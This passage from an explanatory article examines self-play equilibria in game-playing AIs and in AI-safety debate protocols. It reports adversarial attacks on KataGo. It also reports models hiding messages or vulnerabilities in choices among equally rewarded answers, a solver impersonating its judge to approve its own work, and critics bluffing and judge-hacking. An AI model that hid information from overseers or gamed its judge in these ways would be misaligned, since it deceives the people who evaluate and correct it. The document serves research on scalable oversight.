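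In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others, and new adversaries beat all three.

| Defence | How the new adversary won | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
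| Known attack positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which did not involve rings, exploited Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones and then needed to capture one back, but the adversary had arranged the board so that the rule blocked the recapture. This brought a dead group of the adversary's stones back to life. KataGo made the mistake even though its network receives the moves this rule forbids as part of its input.

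For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, and each new adversary usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. The final version remained vulnerable despite this apparently steady progress on both sides. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, and was trained with less than 5% of the final version's compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits.

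The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The ninth adversary beat all of those versions too, so Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training. A developer who had stopped after one of those earlier rounds might have wrongly concluded that KataGo was now robust.

The third defence tested an explanation from KataGo's developer. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and the rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which doesn't have this built-in focus on neighbourhoods. The program reached top human level with 32,768 visits, but a retrained adversary won 78% of games against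 it even when the program used twice as many visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests do not show how exploitable the networks of 2025 and 2026 are. Beating the old adversaries would not show that a newer network is secure, because the networks that Tseng and colleagues defeated had also learned to beat those adversaries.

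### What kind of point KataGo had reached

KataGo was far from a global equilibrium, but Tseng and colleagues suggest that it may have reached a local one. They argue that playing only against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, so that training gets stuck. They reached this idea mainly by ruling out the network design, and they present it as a likely remaining candidate.

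The Go attacks don't test for a local equilibrium, because the adversaries started from random weights or an earlier adversary's weights, not from a copy of KataGo's. KataGo was also still training, and its weaknesses changed over time. An adversary that beat the strongest 2022 network did not do well against a much earlier checkpoint, and an adversary trained against that checkpoint did not do well against later ones. KataGo may therefore have been moving between exploitable policies without settling on one.

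The local tests described earlier also fit KataGo imperfectly. KataGo's updates train the network to copy the results of its own search, so training can settle wherever the network's outputs match those results in the positions that self-play visits. Training barely constrains the network in positions that self-play rarely reaches. Ring positions are rare in ordinary self-play, so the coefficient $C$ from the result for stochastic games would be very large for them.

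But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the defended networks trained on many ring positions and still failed when the adversary changed the ring's size or the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle. The networks apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule for judging them.

### Would more search or more varied opponents help?

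More search makes KataGo harder to beat. The ring adversary's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 72% at 10 million. After the nine rounds of training, the separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo's search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits.

That second drop overstates the protection, because the 4% reflected the limits of one adversary. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of its games against the same network with 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues conclude that search helps but will not make a program fully robust by itself.

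The other common proposal is to train against more varied opponents. The best-known precedent is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which beat top human players in 2019. It trained in a league of many agents, some of which played only to find weaknesses in the others. Such a league can correct weaknesses that would never come up in games between identical copies, but only if its exploiting agents find them. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, some of the agents meant to find weaknesses failed.

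Finding weaknesses also takes a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* says that population methods may need a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of distinct situations in the game. Tseng and colleagues still think KataGo might become robust if it trained against enough different attacks, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. They recommend research on faster ways to produce attacks. Like Wang and colleagues, they also suggest that leagues, other population methods or DeepNash's algorithm might do better than plain self-play, but neither group tested these in Go.

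### Games small enough to measure exactly

Some of those alternatives have been tested exactly in smaller games. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games with hidden information: a dice-bluffing game, and two versions each of noughts and crosses and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board.

Three of the algorithms, including magnetic mirror descent, were general-purpose policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that did better than average. Here their training also included a bonus for keeping play random. The other four were a double oracle method, neural fictitious self-play, the regularised Nash dynamics used in DeepNash, and a method based on minimising regret. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, with three random seeds per setting.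 They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that the comparison would not depend on a lucky first run.

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the policy gradient methods, and the double oracle method did especially badly. Rudolph and colleagues halve exploitability, so on their scale 1 means that a best response always wins. In the four board games, the double oracle method's median exploitability across settings was at least 0.98. Even its better settings, at the tenth percentile, scored between 0.72 and 0.80. When each new opponent trained for 20 times as many games, these scores worsened to between 0.88 and 0.97. The total training budget was fixed, so longer training for each opponent probably meant fewer opponents.

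This is evidence that a population of opponents does not automatically bring low exploitability. It is weaker evidence about what a large league could achieve, since each run lasted only 10 million steps and used the original double oracle method instead of one of its many later variants. Rudolph and colleagues also expected the policy gradient methods to win, and they ask readers to scrutinise how they tuned the other methods.

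The amount of randomness strongly affected the results. The policy gradient methods did best on average when the weight on the randomness bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2, but the default in popular software is between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who used the defaults could easily have blamed self-play for the resulting exploitability.

One of the games, the standard version of 3-by-3 Hex with hidden moves, has a solution that is simple to check. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy that always wins for the first player. They proved this by calculating that it wins with probability exactly 1 against an opponent who picks every legal move with equal probability. That opponent could play any possible sequence of replies, so no sequence can beat the strategy. A sample of games would not prove this, because a losing sequence might not come up.

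Win rates in matches between the trained programs ranked the algorithms in much the same order as exploitability did. This somewhat supports using win rates in larger games, where nothing better is available. But a ranking shows only which method is better, and the best program in a group can still be far from equilibrium.

### What the Stratego results establish

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. Nobody can compute exploitability in a game this large, so the claim that DeepNash reached an approximate equilibrium rests on the algorithm's theory and on match results. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against humans on the website Gravon and at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the team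 used what he found to improve the program.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that the Gravon matches were a weak test. Most strong players had left the site by then. DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Luck decides many games of Stratego, so these losses don't rule out an approximate equilibrium, but they are a reason to doubt that DeepNash had reached one.

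Sokota and colleagues built their own program, Ataraxos. Its training starts with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, and gradually reduces both. No convergence proof covers a pull that weakens in this way. In practice, when the pull weakened too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

The main evaluation of Ataraxos gave a human a fair chance to find a weakness. Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, played 20 games against the program over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. He won 1 game, drew 4 and lost 15. In a separate demonstration at the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games.

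Ataraxos also searches before each move, which raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the searched move close to the network's own choice, the rating fell to 1,733, below its rating without search. They explain that the search, which uses the network to simulate the opponent, had adapted to quirks of the network that real opponents do not share. KataGo's search also uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, which may be one reason it needs so many visits to notice the ring attack.

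A more recent case also relies on match results. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy gradient self-play. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Straka, Lisý and Schmid found that a running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights, and Sokota and colleagues found the average similar or better. Averaging can work here because the checkpoints come from one run and are close together. The average's advantage also suggests that the latest weights were still changing, since the average would soon match them if they had stopped.

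None of these matches is as hard a test as the one KataGo failed. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness, whereas the ring adversary trained for more than 2,000 GPU days and could run KataGo's network on any position. A comparable test of Ataraxos would freeze it and train a new opponent against it. Sokota and colleagues have released their code and put the training cost at less than $8,000, so an attack with the same 14% share of the compute would cost roughly $1,100. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness until they trained an opponent to look for one.

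## Equilibria that the designers did not intend

KataGo would have had no blind spots at a global equilibrium, but a game meant to produce honest answers can reach an exact global equilibrium and still fail to produce them. The game may have other equilibria that score the same but lead to different behavior, or one in which the players' messages carry no information. Or the only equilibrium may be one that nobody wanted. More training solves none of these problems, because the players are already doing what the game rewards.

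### Equal scores, different behaviour

The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game share one value, as Nash noted, and players from different equilibria can also be combined. A single chain of inequalities proves both. Suppose $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ are both equilibria. Each player's policy is a best response to its partner's, so

$$u_1(p,q) \ge u_1(p',q) \ge u_1(p',q') \ge u_1(p,q') \ge u_1(p,q).$$

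The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all of these payoffs are equal. Policy $p$ does as well against $q'$ as the best response $p'$ does, and $q'$ does as well against $p$ as $q$ does, so $(p,q')$ is also an equilibrium. A developer could take player 1 from one perfectly trained run and player 2 from another and get the same payoffs. This can fail in games that are not zero-sum, such as the Stag Hunt, where a stag hunter paired with a rabbit hunter would catch nothing.

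But the proof covers only payoffs. Suppose a judge scores programs by whether they pass a set of tests, and two programs both pass, but one has a security hole. Policies that write either program, or any mixture of the two, receive the same payoff at equilibrium. The reward doesn't favor either program, so which one the model writes depends on what it tended to write before self-play and on chance.

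In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) consider a model that deliberately chooses among answers that earn the same reward. If a question has eight such answers, the choice can carry three bits of hidden information, and the choices across a thousand such questions can carry 3,000 bits. A model could use these choices to plant vulnerabilities, or to leave messages for later copies of itself, without giving up any reward.

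One remedy is to reward randomness directly. Pfau and Irving doubt this is enough, because a model can look random by varying its variable names while making the same important choices as before. They propose a zero-sum game instead. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some answers evil, and Alice then answers the question without seeing the rule. Alice wins if her answer is not evil. If it is evil, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar answer that scores about as well and is not evil.

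When four answers are equally good, Bob does best by allowing only one, chosen at random. If Alice favours some answers, she must give another less than a quarter of the time, and Bob can allow only that one. Alice's only equilibrium policy is therefore to give each answer a quarter of the time, which leaves no room for a hidden message.

Answers chosen at random can still be bad. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score, and conclude that at least half of Alice's answers will be good. That conclusion requires a different good answer for each bad one. If three sabotaged programs all resemble the same sound one, a uniform choice among the four produces sabotage 75% of the time.

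A commenter on the proposal objected that the game could make a well-behaved model worse. If Alice never gave evil answers, Bob could win by reversing the labels and forbidding good answers, so Alice would have to give evil answers some of the time. A co-author replied that Bob would usually prefer narrower rules, which mostly concern harmless features of an answer. The co-author also conceded that keeping the total probability of any evil answer low would require a very strong assumption, and doubted that this assumption holds for backdoors in code. So the game may stop a model from pursuing one hidden aim across many answers, but it is a weak defence where a single bad answer would be disastrous.

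The honesty theorem for prover-estimator debate holds at every approximate equilibrium of the game, so the prover's correctness does not depend on which equilibrium the players reach. The prover can still choose how to word its subclaims, however, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list information hidden in those subclaims as an unsolved problem.

### Messages that carry no information

The discussion so far has treated the judge as a fixed part of the rules. A judge that learns during training is another player, and its best policy depends on what the debaters' messages have come to mean. Economists call a simple version of this situation cheap talk. An informed sender sends a message that the receiver can't verify and that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver then acts.

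Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium. If the sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows, the receiver should ignore them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender has no reason to make them informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what other equilibria are possible when the two players' interests partly agree. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

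Suppose an adviser knows a number $\theta$, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The listener wants to choose an action as close to $\theta$ as possible, but the adviser wants the action to be $\theta + b$. The adviser cannot report the exact number credibly, because a listener who believed it would give the adviser a reason to exaggerate. It can only report which of several intervals contains the number. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on cheap talk, derives the condition on the boundaries $\theta_n$ of these intervals:

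$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the adviser can report which of two intervals contains the number, 0 to 0.3 or 0.3 to 1, and the listener responds with 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary is 0.3 because an adviser who knows that the number is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Three intervals are impossible because one boundary would have to be negative. With two intervals, the listener's average squared error is about 0.031, against 0.083 under babbling, and the adviser is better off too. But if they are babbling, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If $b$ is 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

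Some theory favours the more informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a result that assumes the sender is honest, and the receiver credulous, with some small probability. If higher numbers also never lead to lower messages or lower actions, only certain informative equilibria survive (in this example, the one with the most intervals). Pretrained language models seem to fit the first condition, since they start with ordinary meanings for words and some tendency to use them truthfully. Nobody has shown that this is enough to prevent self-play from ending in babbling.

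A second sender can also make honest reporting an equilibrium. If both senders like the same action least, the receiver can threaten to take it whenever their reports disagree. This does not work in debate, because the verdict one debater likes least is the one the other likes most.

Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium of a cheap-talk game is uninformative if the sender always wants the receiver to choose 1 over 0, whatever the truth is. A model rewarded for making a judge say "yes" is in this position, so any useful information has to come from the judge's ability to check what the model says.

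### Who chooses first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies two networks that learn together, a prover and a verifier. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The more powerful prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. The designers want the prover to send a proof whenever the correct answer is yes, and the verifier to accept only valid proofs.

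Whether this outcome is an equilibrium depends on the order in which the players choose their policies, and on when they learn the question.

| Order | Is the intended outcome an equilibrium? | Other equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first, before it learns the question | Yes | None that fail |
| Both choose at once, before they learn the question | Yes | The verifier ignores the prover |
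| Prover chooses first, and both learn the question last | Not in general | The prover gives no useful information |
| Verifier learns the question before it chooses | Not in general | The verifier answers directly and needs no proof |

In the last case, the verifier's policy only has to work for one question with a known answer. In practice, this could correspond to a judge that has memorised its training questions and no longer needs the debate.

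The paper's smallest game shows that moving first matters. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prover sees it and may send either the true value or a blank, and the verifier gives a probability that the input is 1. The prover's loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the verifier's probability always stays between 1% and 99%.

- If the prover sends a 1 whenever the input is 1, the verifier always knows the input, and the prover's average loss is 2.31.
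- If the prover always sends a blank to a verifier that has already committed to distrusting blanks, its loss is 4.61.
- If the prover always sends a blank and the verifier then adapts, the verifier can only answer 50%, and the prover's loss is 0.69.

So the prover sends proofs to a verifier that has committed itself, and prefers silence if it can commit first.

Gradient descent can lead to either the intended outcome or silence in this game. Anil and colleagues let the verifier reach its best response between the prover's updates. If each prover update treats the verifier as fixed, training reaches the intended outcome from any starting point that gives every permitted message a nonzero probability. If the updates account for how the verifier will respond, training ends in silence.

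This seems to conflict with prover-estimator debate, where the prover commits first and the equilibrium is still honest, but that game is zero-sum. Once the follower in a zero-sum game is at a smooth best response, a slight change in that response leaves both payoffs almost unchanged, so the leader gains nothing by anticipating it. In the prover-verifier game, both players gain when the verifier accepts a true "yes", and the two kinds of update can point in opposite directions. Developers therefore cannot assume that an order of play that suits one of these games will suit the other.

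Anil and colleagues also tried a visual task. Each image contained a small red or blue plus sign, and the verifier could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to direct it to the right part. They warn that the verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of success, because the verifier may have learned to detect an accidental feature of the prover's messages that reveals the answer. They therefore froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. They also optimised the messages directly.

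The frozen verifier still accepted all the true claims and rejected nearly all the false ones. A verifier trained with a helpful prover, which never argued for a wrong answer, rejected none of the false claims. But these results come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. They show that training can find a sound protocol on a small task, and are weaker evidence that continued training would preserve it.

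### A judge with a bias

A game with a fixed judge may lack a good equilibrium. Suppose a proposer writes a solution, a critic comments on it, and a judge accepts or rejects it. Training rewards the proposer if the judge accepts the solution and the critic if the judge rejects it. The table gives invented probabilities that the judge accepts.

| | Honest critique | Harsh critique |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.90 | 0.20 |
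| Wrong solution | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A harsh critique lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 0.90 to 0.20 for correct solutions and from 0.30 to 0.05 for incorrect ones, so the critic always does better with a harsh critique. The proposer does better with a correct solution under either kind of critique. The only equilibrium is therefore a correct solution with a harsh critique, and the judge rejects 80% of these solutions. Exploitability is zero at this equilibrium, so a run that reached it would pass every test for equilibrium.

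The harsh critique also weakens the proposer's incentive to be correct. A correct solution raises the chance of acceptance by 60 percentage points with an honest critic but by only 15 with a harsh one. A developer would need about 11 times as many debates to establish with the same confidence that correct solutions do better. The training signal from sampled debates is weak for the same reason.

The good half of this equilibrium, in which the proposer gives correct solutions, is not secure either. If the judge accepted wrong solutions 25% of the time after a harsh critique, instead of 5%, the critic would still choose to be harsh and the proposer would switch to wrong solutions. The safety case's claim that the system rarely makes mistakes would then be false. A developer who had tested the judge only with honest critiques would not detect the higher acceptance rate.

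According to another comment on Pfau and Irving's post, such a test has to work after the proposer has learned not to look suspicious, which means that pointing out real flaws must still win more often than inventing fake ones. Early in training, most real flaws may be obvious, so honest criticism wins easily. Once the proposer has stopped making obvious mistakes, the remaining flaws are harder to explain, and an invented one may be just as convincing. Researchers have already seen language models exploit their judges in this general way.

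*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. If the judge picks whichever debater gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, a debater who says 99.99% wins 98% of the time against one who honestly says 98%. The only equilibrium is for both debaters to claim certainty. Changing the scoring sometimes fixes this kind of problem.

Barnes and Christiano replaced this with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by reporting the true probability. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater averages −0.098 and the overconfident one −0.184, because the score heavily penalises the overconfident debater's rare mistakes. The rule works only if the debaters maximise their average score. If they still maximise their chance of outscoring the opponent, the overconfident debater wins as often as before.

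### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they could not fix, which they call obfuscated arguments. In experiments with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number formed by multiplying two primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims it has none, and splits this into the subclaims that there is no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but not which one, and each further split leads to the same difficulty.

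Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge, who could learn to distrust it, but they describe a more general method. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim is true, then repeats the process. After ten independent subclaims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so the debater almost certainly has a false assumption to build on, without knowing which one it is.

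The judge then sees a long argument in which one debater trusts every step and the other says there must be a mistake. The judge sees the same thing when a dishonest debater attacks an honest argument. Checking a few steps at random does not help much, because almost every step of the dishonest argument is right, as is every step of the honest one. The judge can accept such arguments, which rewards lies, or reject them, which punishes some honest debaters.

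Checking the whole argument would settle the matter, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a human can check may be far too long to write out, even when a model's computation is short.

Prover-estimator debate is designed to work even when nobody can find the flaw in an argument. Suppose a prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It splits the numbers below the square root into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor, though one of them must. The estimator can treat each of these ten subclaims as equally likely to be the false one, giving each a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for some interval, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it averages zero unless it has information about where the factor is.

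A dishonest estimator could describe a sound argument in the same way, so the protocol needs stability. For example, an honest argument might have three levels, with each claim resting on ten subclaims that must all be true. The estimator can deny the conclusion completely while doubting each subclaim by only 10% at the first level, 1% at the second and 0.1% at the third.

With the stakes from the earlier example ($\rho = 4$), the honest prover loses its starting reward of 1/256, or about 0.004 points, to this denial and wins back only 0.001 when a human checks a subclaim at the bottom. But if the argument is stable with $\rho = 4$, the largest doubt can shrink by at most a factor of four per level, so at least 1/64 remains at the bottom. That is worth about 0.016 points to the prover, so there is no longer anything to gain from a false denial.

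Barnes and Christiano had suggested that a debate might verify arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a condition and a proof. Stability also strengthens the training signal. If each claim has 12 subclaims and a debate follows them at random for three levels, it reaches one particular flaw on average once in 1,728 debates. With $\rho = 4$, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need only around $4^3 = 64$ debates for a useful signal, ignoring constants.

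That advantage grows with the number of subclaims, but so does the bound on the estimator's size. The bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about 69 billion for $q = 12$.

The protocol still fails on honest arguments in which every step must be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would cover much of mathematics and some of science, but it might not cover a long engineering argument in which an error in any one of a hundred informal steps could be fatal.

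### Which player the designers care about

In the biased-judge example, the proposer behaves as intended and the critic does not. Whether the equilibrium is acceptable depends on which parts the developer plans to use. A developer who deploys only the proposer gets correct solutions, though the weak reward for correctness makes them harder to reach in training. If the critic is used to review code, it will attack good work, and if the whole system is used as a filter, it will reject four out of five correct solutions.

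Anil and colleagues want a verifier that a dishonest prover cannot fool. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have a theorem that guarantees correct answers from the prover. Their estimator may give probabilities far from the truth on individual questions, as long as the prover cannot exploit them, and they don't claim that the judge's payoffs identify the right side in every debate. A developer who trains with prover-estimator debate therefore cannot rely on the theorem to justify using the scores to decide which answers to trust.

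## Language models trained in adversarial games

The biased-judge example used invented probabilities, but researchers have trained language models in similar games with a solver, a critic and a judge. Most of these experiments use problems with known answers, so researchers can check whether the winning player is right. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the solver or the critic could still gain by changing its policy.

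### Debate before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model writes a solution as Alice, then writes a critique of it as Bob. A frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the rest, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Both roles share one set of weights, and each gets about half of every training batch.

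The judge can solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it, much as a new model would if an older one supervised it. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge sees Alice's solution without a critique. In the other, the true answers replace the judge, which gives a rough ceiling. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

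| Source of Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats answers to the same question as independent. If each question had eight answers that were either all correct or all incorrect, the probability would drop to about 86%.

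The larger difference came after the peak. Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add text that impersonated the judge or Bob and approved of her own solution. About 90% of her solutions contained such text when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, Alice did not learn to do this, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than two percentage points of accuracy to a developer who has no true answers to check against and so can't tell when to stop training.

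Some of this steadiness may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep the two players stable. If each update moves the weights a quarter as far, a whole debate run moves them about as far as the first quarter of the run without an opponent. That quarter ended shortly before impersonation reached 90%. Slower training explains the higher peak less easily, since it would normally just delay the same rise and fall. A run without Bob at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of slower training from the effect of having an opponent.

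### Whether the debaters had settled

Kenton and colleagues ran a cross-play test on debates with a 100-word limit on critiques, matching checkpoints 5% of training apart. The results are the best evidence in these experiments that play settles. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, while Bob improved against a fixed Alice for only about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and accuracy on new problems also levelled off at about the 40% mark. However, the reduced learning rate makes neighbouring checkpoints more alike, so slow drift could produce the same results.

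Another measurement suggests that some drift remained. Kenton and colleagues track how well the judge's verdicts match the truth with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The coefficient declined under debate, though much more slowly than without an opponent. The judge is frozen, so the decline must come from changes in what the debaters write.

Neither measurement tests for a local or global equilibrium. Training a new opponent against each frozen debater would. Kenton and colleagues ran a related experiment, in which they froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Because this Alice was an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash that had never trained in debate, and Bob was rewarded for truth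 instead of for beating her, the result doesn't measure how exploitable the trained Alice was. It does suggest that when Bob stopped improving in the main runs, the model had some unused ability to find errors.

Kenton and colleagues also changed the players' starting behaviour, telling Alice in her prompt to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Her accuracy began much lower than without this instruction but reached a similar peak, because she learned to ignore it. This is mild evidence that training does not get stuck near a bad start, although a prompt is easier to override than a habit in the weights. But with a weakened judge, Bob, the critic, learned to bluff even without an instruction to mislead, and when he had one, training did not correct his behaviour and the judge made more mistakes.

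Kenton and colleagues also rely on a local argument about collusion. They start from models that do not already collude and hope that training will not move them towards it. This is reasonable in a zero-sum game, because a debater that helps its opponent fool the judge gives up reward. But the argument covers only models that start out competing. A model that already colludes might never try the behaviour that would earn it more reward, which is the exploration problem again.

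### The critic's advantage

Bob speaks after Alice and can tailor his critique to her solution. In early runs with no limit on his output, his critiques grew much longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. With nearly all her solutions rejected, Alice had little incentive to make them correct, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

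Training had worked, since Bob was doing what the game rewarded. The problem was in the last of the four links, between equilibrium and intended behaviour. Kenton and colleagues therefore changed the game, limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising Bob for exceeding the limit. All their successful runs used this restricted game, so they are evidence only about it. Its equilibria need not be equilibria of the original game, where Bob could gain by writing more.

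Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way. The restriction has a drawback, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Developers also have to choose the word limit by trial and error. A developer who didn't have the true answers could notice that Bob was winning almost every debate, but couldn't tell which limit made Alice most accurate.

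Even under the limit, Bob did not become honest. When his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, he often did so early in training. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved the same as when his prompt told him to find the strongest evidence against Alice. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

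Kenton and colleagues accept Bob's lies because they plan to deploy only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts, and consider the protocol to be working correctly when he lies, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. They concede that Bob's use of capital letters and demands for a verdict look like judge hacking and don't inspire confidence.

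A third turn, in which Alice replies to the critique, helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Alice's accuracy held up best when she could reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no opponent. The three-turn game with the weak judge nearly matched the two-turn game with the standard one. However, Alice used her extra turn partly for bold type and accusations against Bob. With the standard judge, the extra turn brought no benefit.

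Another of their experiments helps explain why models learn to hack the judge so easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers overfitted badly, while the model that learned from the judge still raised its reward on new problems. One way of fooling the judge can work on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. The earlier concern was that training might miss a better strategy because it is rare, but in these games training may also find unwanted strategies more easily than the intended ones.

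### A similar debate with a worse judge

A smaller experiment from 2026 had a mixed result. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, debated solutions to problems from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged the debates. In the longer version of the game, the critic responded to the solution, the solver replied, and the critic responded again.

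The solver's accuracy rose during training and ended between that of a solver with no opponent and that of one trained on true answers. But the judge became much less reliable after about 50 updates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution strongly. In the longer game, it often agreed with the solution at first and attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a judge as capable as the debaters. Both runs seem to have been moving toward the equilibrium of the biased-judge example, in which the solution is correct and the critique is harsh. These results come from a single random seed, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

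Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to how well the models performed at the start of training. By their account, Qwen could already solve most of the problems and recognise correct solutions, so the other team had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic gets little practice at finding real errors when most solutions are correct. If 95% of solutions are right, one debate in 20 contains an error, and the critic can win the other 19 only by persuading the judge to reject a correct answer. In the DeepMind runs, over a third of the solutions were wrong at the start and about a quarter at the end.

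That probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also came to dominate in the DeepMind runs without a word limit, which started from the same unsaturated model. The word limit, the stronger judge and the lack of a second attack by the critic are other plausible reasons for the better result.

The two studies also don't show that the same game leads to different equilibria from different starting points, because they used different judges and rules. Each could have been approaching an equilibrium of its own game. To isolate the effect of the starting model, a developer would vary only that model, keep the judge and rules fixed, and then have the trained debaters play each other, as in the earlier comparison of random seeds.

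### Prover-estimator debate with small models

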